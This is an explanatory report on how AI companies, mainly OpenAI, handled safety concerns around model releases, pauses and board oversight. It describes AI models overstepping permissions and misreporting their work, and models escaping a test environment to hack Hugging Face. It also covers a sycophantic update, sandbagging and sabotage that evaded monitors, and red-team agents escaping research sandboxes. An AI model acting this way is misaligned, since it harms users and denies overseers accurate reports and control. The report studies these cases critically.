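In one concession to the concerns, Google released Bard as an "experimental" product with disclaimers, as HotHardware's *Google's Bard AI Slammed As A Pathological Liar And Worse Than Useless* describes. 9to5Google gave Google some credit for warning users that Bard might display inaccurate information. Such a warning is much less helpful to a novice diver, who can't tell which part of an answer is wrong, than to someone who is drafting an essay and can check the facts.

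Google told Bloomberg that it was continuing to invest in the teams that apply its AI principles, which does not address whether anyone overruled the risk evaluation. The evidence that staff objected is strong, since it includes documents and many sources, and Gennai's reply is more about her share of the decision than about the warning itself. But releasing Bard broke no safety framework, because no frontier company had published one yet. The staff were worried about a chatbot giving bad advice, a much smaller danger than those the frameworks now cover.

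### GPT-4o: one week to test

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to use its Preparedness Framework, which was then five months old. The company's leaders set a launch date in May 2024, and testers had to fit the safety evaluations into one week. Before testing began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a launch party. Employees complained at the time about the rushed testing, according to a Washington Post investigation that the Sun Journal republished, and one person familiar with the matter told the Post that "we basically failed at the process."

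The employees objected to how the company tested the model. Many expected GPT-4o to pass, and the Post does not report that it failed any test. The Post also doesn't explain why the leaders chose that date.

A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team described the company's preparations to the Post. In April, he told executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that the timing would be tight. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team then held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that testing could start as soon as the model arrived. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

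The fallback was a good idea because testers could raise a problem, and OpenAI could change what it released, without moving the launch date. But it only worked for problems that testers could find and understand within the week. If an evaluator noticed something odd on day six and needed ten days to investigate, the fallback would have helped only if the executives considered an unexplained result alarming.

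OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. She said the company had held back some multimedia features to continue safety work on them, and had committed to allowing more time in future. The preparedness representative thought a week was enough to complete the tests but admitted that the timing was "squeezed". He said the team's reaction afterwards was "Let's not do it again."

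Both sides agree that the tests took a week and that the schedule was tight, but they disagree about whether a week was enough. The facts they agree on are unusually secure for a story that depends on anonymous sources. The Post also quotes William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, on a pattern of rushed safety work, but he had resigned in February, before these tests. Jan Leike, who helped lead a separate safety team, resigned within days of the launch and publicly criticized the company's priorities.

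### Testing time falls from months to days

By 2025, short testing periods seem to have become normal at OpenAI. The company used to allow months for safety tests but now gave testers days, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4. For newer models, they sometimes had less than a week, which one current tester called "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, who also described testing as less thorough and short of resources, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

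Four days after the report, OpenAI explained why it uses automated tests in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. It argued that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training than before, so it releases them more often and needs faster tests. It said it would periodically check the automated tests with slower, deeper studies.

This is a reasonable reply to the complaint about time. A computer can put a model through thousands of questions overnight, so a week in 2025 could include more testing than a month in 2023. It answers the complaint about thoroughness less well, because people still do much of the work of finding out what a model can be made to do.

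OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) shows how much human work safety testing can involve. Before OpenAI released the model, which writes software, in February 2026, expert attackers spent 3,526 hours trying to get past one of its safeguards, a system that blocks dangerous hacking requests. At 40 hours a week, that is about 88 weeks of work for one person, or one week for 88 people. OpenAI made time for this by starting early, in December and January, with the safeguard attached to earlier models. It acknowledged that the newer model could change some results, though probably not by much.

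Starting tests early is sensible for safeguards, but it works less well for concerns about the new model's own behaviour, which nobody can observe until the model exists.

Having fewer testers could also make testing less thorough. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

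### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. The chatbot flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. These testers talk at length with each new model to catch things that automated tests miss. They did not identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI does not say that any of them asked for a delay.

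OpenAI's automated tests found no problems, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. It used its tests for problems such as deception mostly to track progress, and they did not block launches.

The user trial was also poorly suited to catching flattery because of how OpenAI had trained the update. During reinforcement learning, reward signals score the model's answers, and OpenAI had added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. In the trial, OpenAI then judged the updated model partly by how many thumbs-ups users gave it, and a model that has learned to win thumbs-ups will do well on that measure.

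OpenAI describes the choice as whether to withhold an update with positive results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update, and now calls that "the wrong call". It doesn't mention a deadline or a rival, or name the person who made the decision. By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, the problem was clear. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version.

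Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest miss was giving automated tests and user trials more weight than its human testers' concerns, though this is easier to see in hindsight. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, pointed out that strange models are common during development, and that relying on a tester's feeling is risky when hundreds of other signals look fine. Judging the decision fairly would require knowing how often OpenAI's testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless, which OpenAI does not disclose. If they feel uneasy about every update, the company had little reason to stop this one.

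OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's honesty, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgment and user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. These changes give staff a way to raise some concerns outside the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's account is the best available evidence of how a company weighed a concern, because OpenAI had little reason to invent an embarrassing account of its own decision. However, it did choose what to include. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, which considers the release premature, quotes an OpenAI model designer who said the update also launched with a system message that had unintended effects on its behaviour, so the training signals may be only part of the explanation.

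### GPT-5.3-Codex: what did the rule require?

OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 in an effort to regain its lead in AI coding. Fortune (2026) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required several safeguards for a model with that rating. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left one out.

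The missing safeguard was protection against the model misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research. The framework requires this protection for large-scale internal deployment, so the dispute is mainly about OpenAI's employees using the model. OpenAI disagrees that the requirement applied, and told Nolan it was confident it had complied with the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

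The argument is about a table in the framework. For High cybersecurity capability, the table lists protection against misalignment during large-scale internal deployment as a required safeguard, with no further condition. In the next cell, which explains the risk, OpenAI writes that a model able to bypass technical safeguards could undermine control of all other risks "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing them. OpenAI says it meant the safeguard to be required only when a model also has long-range autonomy. It believes GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, so it did not consider the safeguard mandatory.

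A second table in the framework, on risks that OpenAI is still studying, leaves the question open. In the row for long-range autonomy, OpenAI suggests requiring a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any category. That could mean any model rated High, or only one that also has long-range autonomy.

The critics' reading fits the text better, because people normally write a condition into the requirement it limits. OpenAI's reading partly fits the rule's purpose, since a model that needs constant direction is less likely to sabotage anything. But OpenAI didn't explain this reading until launch day, when it said in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project argues that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

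OpenAI also handled two uncertainties in opposite ways. It was not certain whether the model had High hacking ability, so it took precautions as if it did. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that it also lacked robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, but it treated that lack of evidence as a reason not to require the safeguard. According to the same document, a US government testing centre saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. Experts were using the model at the time, so this doesn't prove that it could run an attack alone, but it makes OpenAI's confidence less convincing.

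OpenAI had been monitoring its internally deployed models for five months and saw signs that GPT-5.3-Codex had little tendency to misbehave. But the monitoring happened after the fact, and OpenAI concedes it would not have been adequate for the report the framework requires on internal deployment risks. If the critics' reading is correct, OpenAI had not met that requirement.

The objection to the launch came from people outside OpenAI who had read the company's rules. No one has reported that its safety staff objected, and OpenAI told Nolan that its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed that the model had not shown long-range autonomy.

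They could also appeal to California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026 and requires large AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. According to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size.

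The question came back in July 2026, when two later OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, broke into Hugging Face and reportedly operated on their own for days. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, asking where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. OpenAI did not answer specific questions about its risk levels but said it was conducting a thorough review. More capable models than GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the attack, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous. But even on its own reading, OpenAI had only about five months to prepare before it needed the safeguard. By November, OpenAI was monitoring every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

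Almost all the evidence here is public, so readers can compare the rule with the launch themselves. The system card also shows how routinely a company launches with known flaws. The expert attackers found six prompts that got past the hacking safeguard on every sample request they tried, and the UK's AI Security Institute built another in about ten hours. OpenAI judged that the attackers' findings need not block the launch, because it had other layers of protection and could fix the gaps later. Few models would reach customers if every known flaw stopped a release, so an unresolved finding does not by itself show that a company was reckless.

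### Similar disputes at Google and xAI

Gallagher, of the Midas Project, describes two further cases. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had also run further evaluations and that these supported the release.

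Gemini 3.1 Pro came out the following week. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on it all along, which would mean that users had access to an unannounced model for seven days. The size of the jump and the timing make this guess plausible, but Google has better information than its critics. Nothing in the account suggests that Google's own staff asked for a delay.

xAI's case involves a clearer rule. Its August 2025 framework set a limit of 50% on MASK, the lying test. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI's justification was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. She replies that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts on a user's behalf than when it only chats, and coding models often do act. xAI's explanation would have been more convincing if it had exempted coding models when it wrote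 the rule.

Lawsuits may eventually reveal more about such decisions. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they launched ChatGPT deceptively and disregarded safety warnings, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The complaint is weak evidence of what happened inside the company, because the attorney general claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and alleges everything else "upon information and belief".

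### Would a veto have helped?

Critics of these launches often want safety staff to have the power to stop a release, which no frontier company clearly gives them. That power would have helped in some of these cases but made little difference in others.

| How the concern failed | Case | Would a veto for safety staff have stopped the launch? | What else might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager overruled a written assessment | Bard | Probably | An appeal to someone outside the product's chain of command |
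| The deadline left little time to find a problem or object | GPT-4o | Probably not, since staff expected the model to pass | A minimum testing period |
| Good measurements outweighed a worry nobody had measured | April 2025 update | Only if a tester had used it on a hunch | The right to ask for a short extension |
| The company chose the reading of its own rule | GPT-5.3-Codex | No, since its advisers reportedly agreed | A published interpretation before testing |

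A minimum testing period would have to start when the testers receive the final version of the model. Otherwise engineers could keep changing it until the last day. The drawback is that any late improvement, even one that makes the model safer, would restart the testing period. A company could reasonably exempt small fixes, but someone outside the launch team would then need to decide what counts as small.

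In the April 2025 case, a veto would have been too drastic. A tester who thinks a model feels slightly off is unlikely to cancel a launch, and colleagues would soon ignore a tester who did so every month. The same tester might readily ask for three more days and a few hundred extra conversations. The problem became obvious within two days of wider use, so a short extension with more volunteers might have caught it.

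A disputed rule is easy to fix if the company acts early. OpenAI could have published its reading of the misalignment requirement months before it had a model that would benefit from the exemption. Outsiders could then have argued about whether the rule was wise without suspecting that OpenAI had chosen that reading to fit a launch.

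## When have companies held a model back, and why?

Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, by the summer of 2022 but held it back to do more safety testing and to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Claude reached the public only in March 2023. Nobody can check whether the public would have taken to an earlier Claude as it took to ChatGPT, so the common claim that waiting lost Anthropic its chance to lead the consumer market can't be confirmed. The race started without Anthropic, so holding Claude back delayed the race by a few months at most.

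OpenAI's delay in July 2025 was probably cheaper. The company had planned to publish an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run on their own computer, and had already postponed it once that summer. On 12 July, Altman wrote that OpenAI needed time for "additional safety tests" and did not know how long they would take, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*. OpenAI published the model in early August, about three weeks late. Extra testing before release is much more valuable for an open-weight model because a company can't recall copies that people have downloaded, whereas OpenAI was able to withdraw the update that made GPT-4o flatter users within days.

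In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. The Brazilian magazine Veja describes this decision as a cancelled launch in *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema*, and reports that Anthropic released a version derived from Mythos in June under tighter restrictions. The skill that made Mythos dangerous would also have made it valuable to customers, many of whom would pay to find flaws in their own systems.

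### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI held back far more work between July and September 2026. The trouble began in July, when models that customers were not using broke out of a controlled environment during a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face and four unnamed services (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). One of the models was an internal research prototype that the company had never intended to release, according to an OpenAI update (2026). OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it.

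OpenAI had no plan to release that prototype, so a rule about releases could not have kept it away from Hugging Face. Most of the pauses that followed were therefore in training, testing and internal use.

OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked the remaining jobs one by one before letting them resume.

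In August, OpenAI had a separate concern about Astra, a model it was preparing for release that had played no part in the breach. On the night of August 6, after several days of test results, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements.

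| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI held back | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|
| July, after the breach | Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use internet-capable tools | A limited way to run code, fairly soon |
| 7 August | Internal Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | Astra work that met them |
| 18 August (announcement) | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment, for two weeks; the largest planned run, still on hold | Smaller-scale training and tests |
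| 28 August | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run |
| 1 September | Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, for all but a group of testers | Preparations to release Astra |
| 3 September | The same abilities | The rollout of GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Training, on 1 October |
| 28 September (announcement) | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |

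News reports differed on the scope of the two-week pause. Seetharaman of Reuters wrote that OpenAI had paused "much of its model development", while Fortune wrote of "some aspects of AI training". OpenAI's description in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is closer to Fortune's. The pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI meant to deploy. OpenAI did not announce a halt to pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

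The pause still seems to have been expensive. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", though it gave no figures. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research first, so the pause affected some researchers more than others.

OpenAI also made pausing the default for some alarms during training. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Before a launch, by contrast, safety staff usually have to persuade an executive that there is a reason to wait. This is the nearest thing to a veto that OpenAI has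 described giving its safety staff, but it is limited. It applies to a training job that someone can restart the same afternoon, and a team that paused expensive runs for a string of false alarms might come under pressure to be less strict.

### Did OpenAI stop when its framework told it to?

OpenAI's framework required it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards for that level. The company did not halt all development of Astra. In its 1 September post placing the model at Critical, it wrote that it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release". Smaller-scale work had continued under stricter controls, and the large run for future versions of Astra had restarted four days before the post.

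The company argues that it complied because its safeguards now "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It identifies two ways a model like Astra could cause such harm and describes protections against each:

- Someone could use Astra to attack well-defended systems. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more of these requests, and it refused 91.5% of those in a set of tests that try to trick it into helping, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also made Astra more cautious with accounts it considers higher-risk, and kept the most advanced abilities for a small group of testers, with other defenders to follow.
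- Astra could take harmful actions that nobody asked for. OpenAI trained it to respect limits, and added monitors that check its reasoning and actions and can stop it.

That answers whether Astra was safe enough to release. It only indirectly answers whether OpenAI should have halted development in August, and the post doesn't mention the halting instruction or give a date on which the company had specified a Critical standard.

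OpenAI could argue in its defence that until 1 September it had not found that Astra was Critical, only that it could not rule this out. But the company had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High when it was similarly unsure, and it applied its strictest security requirements to Astra in August for the same reason. It would be odd for this doubt to trigger the security requirements but not the halt.

The better defence rests on the word "specified". OpenAI wrote that it had to specify the safeguards, so it could arguably resume as soon as it had decided what they should be. It set out stricter requirements on 7 August and more on 18 August. On this reading, the halt could have lasted a day or two, or no time at all, so the promise to halt was weak. OpenAI was also deciding what a Critical model needed in the same weeks that it was trying to release one.

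OpenAI seems to have followed the purpose of the instruction fairly well, since it held back much of the riskiest work while waiting for better protection. But it did not clearly follow the instruction's wording if the period began on 7 August.

### What the wait for Astra achieved

On 1 September, OpenAI would not say when Astra would become broadly available, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The rollout began two days later, just under four weeks after OpenAI first warned about the model. OpenAI gave no original release date in its posts from those weeks, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time was delay.

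The released model did better than its predecessor on the behaviour that had caused the breach. OpenAI gave each model very hard hacking tasks and planted decoys to see whether the model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went for the decoys in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a figure of 48% for Sol on what appears to be the same kind of test, and again zero for Astra. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, and Astra set off about half as many alarms for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

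But OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, reports that when testers told the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without getting caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI emphasizes that it had instructed the model to do these things, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

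These findings make the perfect score on the decoy test less reassuring, because the model may have recognized the decoys rather than respected its limits. A LessWrong post, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI presents as better alignment could be a warning sign, and that OpenAI's evidence does not fully support several of its safety claims. The critic accepts most of the company's main findings, including the Critical rating.

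Some of the extra protection could make the product less reliable for customers. OpenAI warned that its monitors could mistakenly slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to hacking. A ChatGPT user might be able to review the action, but if a business was using Astra through its own software, the task would stop. OpenAI was willing to sell the product with this limitation even though a rival's might finish the same task.

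### The September pause

Less than three weeks after the rollout, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, following the internet-access incident of 20 September. Beaumont said the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those three weeks, readers of its public statements would have thought training was still paused.

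During the 11-day pause, OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and some succeeded. They found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's settings, which let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these problems, cut off internet access and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before restarting training, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

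A short pause can therefore be useful if the company uses it to look for problems. In eleven days, OpenAI found real security holes, at least one of which, in a widely used compression tool called Brotli, also threatened other companies. But nobody outside OpenAI had to agree that it had done enough. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so routes that take more effort may remain. In a separate review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

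### GPT-6.1 Astra: a finished model fails

OpenAI was due to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026). Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. On 28 September, after the Wall Street Journal broke the story, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model.

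OpenAI held off on releasing a new model that had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether the model stayed within its task and permissions, and the other measured whether it accurately told users what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

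Jain also described OpenAI's trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and keeping it from giving up at the first difficulty, which staff call laziness. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

Suppose someone asks a model to update the sales figures in a spreadsheet, but the file is in a locked folder. A model that gives up easily reports that it can't open the file. A more persistent one might look for another copy, which is probably fine, or for a colleague's password, which isn't. Training that rewards a model only for finishing the job encourages both kinds of search. If the model then reports that it has updated the figures but doesn't mention using the password, the user has no reason to check how it got access.

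OpenAI had already seen this problem in another model. In a July 2026 post, it described how earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met the limits of a closed test environment, but a new, more persistent model often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside it. OpenAI therefore knew two months before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that persistence could cause this problem. Astra still got worse at staying within its permissions, so the trade-off is evidently not easy to train away.

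Each defect also makes the other more dangerous. A user can often undo the damage if a model oversteps and reports it, but may not find out until something breaks if the model hides it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, compared the halt to a carmaker choosing not to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the information OpenAI had released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

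OpenAI hasn't named the person who made the decision. Beaumont reports that researchers raised the concerns, and Jain spoke for the company. Under the framework, the choice belonged to Altman or someone he had designated, but there is nothing in these accounts about whether the Safety Advisory Group met, what it recommended or whether anyone argued for release. Safety staff may have recommended against the launch and won, or executives may have seen two bad scores and dropped the model before anyone had to make a recommendation. Fazl Barez of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative welcomed the outcome but told the Science Media Centre that outsiders need a way to determine how companies make such decisions.

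After an update made its model too flattering, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with honesty or reliability. That promise may have helped, since both of GPT-6.1 Astra's defects were problems of this kind. This time, the staff also had measurements to show.

### What OpenAI released instead

OpenAI still had new products, having launched the models GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. At its developer conference that same week, it upgraded Sol, its cheaper model, to GPT-6.1, according to Webtekno's Turkish report *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*.

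OpenAI released the shelved model's replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after confirming that it was withholding the earlier version. Fifty days is about the median stay at the top of Epoch's index, but OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra to sell in the meantime. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) points out that the replacement came out just days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI also cut Astra's standard price for developers by 20%.

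It isn't clear that OpenAI fixed both defects. According to the system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting" its work. That sounds a lot like the second reason for rejecting GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

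There are several possible explanations. The new model may leave out much less than GPT-6.1 Astra did. The main problem in September may have been overstepping permissions rather than dishonest reporting. OpenAI had also tightened its monitoring by November, which could justify accepting a slightly less honest model. Or OpenAI may have been less willing to wait a second time. It could settle much of this by publishing GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on the two evaluations next to those of the models before and after it.

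### What do these cases have in common?

OpenAI gives the Hugging Face breach as a reason for its summer pauses. The other patterns here are inferences from a handful of cases, and no company has confirmed them. Companies also choose which delays to announce, so they may have postponed many other models for very different reasons without telling anyone.

Some decisions to hold a model back came soon after a public incident. Before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it had admitted to the breach and, only days before the decision, to agents that had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites. Another accident with a new model would have been very hard to explain. OpenAI's 2025 delay also came within days of a scandal, when xAI's Grok posted antisemitic messages, though OpenAI did not link the two. No comparable accident preceded Anthropic's 2022 decision to hold back Claude.

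**In most cases, the company had something else to sell.** OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 Sol while Astra was held back, and GPT-6 Astra while it worked on a replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic had other Claude models when it restricted Mythos. A new version may also be quick to replace, since the LessWrong critic believes that OpenAI could train most of GPT-6.1 within a week. The first Claude is again the exception, because Anthropic had no earlier chatbot to sell.

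Anthropic paused some of its training environments and Meta delayed its Muse model, which should have made waiting less of a disadvantage for OpenAI. But Anthropic also launched Opus 5.5 to keep pace with Astra, so OpenAI could hardly have counted on its rivals to wait.

GPT-6.1 Astra had **a defect that customers would notice**, unlike Mythos and the first Astra. A business that asks a model to reconcile its accounts will be furious if the model invents the result or opens files without permission, but it loses nothing if the model is also brilliant at hacking other people. The companies restricted access to the dangerous abilities of Mythos and the first Astra and found a way to sell the rest, whereas OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra altogether.

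Having another product to sell seems to matter most, since the company had one in every case but the oldest. A delay would be more impressive if the company had no recent scandal and no other good model, a rival was about to launch, and the reason was a danger its customers would never see. The delay of the first Claude came closest, but it happened before ChatGPT had shown how much money was at stake.

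### Doubts about the companies' motives

The timing of the GPT-6.1 Astra announcement gives reason to suspect that it served OpenAI's interests. It came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, when companies were under pressure to show that they could control their models. OpenAI was also about to host its developer conference, and by November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A company in that position benefits from looking responsible, and warning that a model is too powerful to release also helps promote the next one.

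This explanation fits GPT-6.1 Astra less well than Mythos. It is flattering for a model to be called too good at finding security flaws, but a company would not choose to tell customers who are about to let its agents into their files that the model oversteps its permissions and misreports its work. A newspaper also reported the story before OpenAI made its statement, although the company could have arranged that. It is easier to believe that OpenAI had a more ordinary commercial motive. It may have thought that the model would annoy customers and embarrass the company, though its safety staff could have recommended the same thing for better reasons.

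Denis Newman-Griffis, who researches AI in health at the University of Sheffield, told the Science Media Centre that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see". He wants governments to set enforceable rules. OpenAI's pauses did lead to repairs and keep at least one flawed model from the public, but OpenAI decided when each pause began, what it covered and when it ended.

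Other critics think the companies are too worried. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has dismissed talk of human extinction as "doomsday narratives", and Trump has called the fears a "hoax". David Sacks, who used to advise Trump on AI, said the warnings were "becoming a panic" and that AI companies should manage any risks themselves. Nvidia sells chips to frontier developers, so it has an interest in their not slowing down. People who reject every prediction of extinction can still not want a model that opens files without permission and then gives a false account of what it did. OpenAI also made its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra without any regulator telling it to, which is the approach Sacks recommends.

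## Can a board of directors stop a release?

In principle, a company's board can block a model that the chief executive wants to release. The board can hire and fire the chief executive, and OpenAI's framework explicitly lets its board reverse a launch decision.

A board's legal power to stop a release is not much use if directors learn about a problem after the launch. Most boards meet only a few times a year and get most of their information about the company from the executives they oversee. A board that does try to stop a release may also have to back down or resign if staff and investors side with the chief executive.

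OpenAI's board had the legal power to stop a release in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, but several directors say they lacked reliable information. Three of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman lost their seats when he returned.

### What OpenAI's directors knew

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it needed investors' money in 2019, it created a for-profit company with a cap on returns and left the nonprofit's board in control, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志's retelling of a book by the journalist Karen Hao. Investors had no say in who sat on that board.

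Much of the sworn evidence about the crisis comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, who accused the company in 2024 of betraying its nonprofit mission. The trial began in April 2026. Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had thought the structure could resist pressure from investors. But it needed the company's leaders to keep the board informed, and "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site.

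The best-known complaint is about the launch of ChatGPT. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who was on the board, said that nobody told the directors in advance and that they learned of it on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). This is less damning than it sounds, because OpenAI introduced ChatGPT as a research preview based on technology it was already selling, and few companies would ask their directors to approve that. But it turned out to be the most important launch in the company's history. If executives tell the board only about the launches they expect to matter, the board depends on them to predict correctly which ones will.

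OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models before people used them. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval.

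Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, also described the India episode at the trial. According to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026), she said Microsoft had deployed the model there through its Bing search engine before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Microsoft seems to have skipped the review, so Altman's part, on these accounts, was not reporting it.

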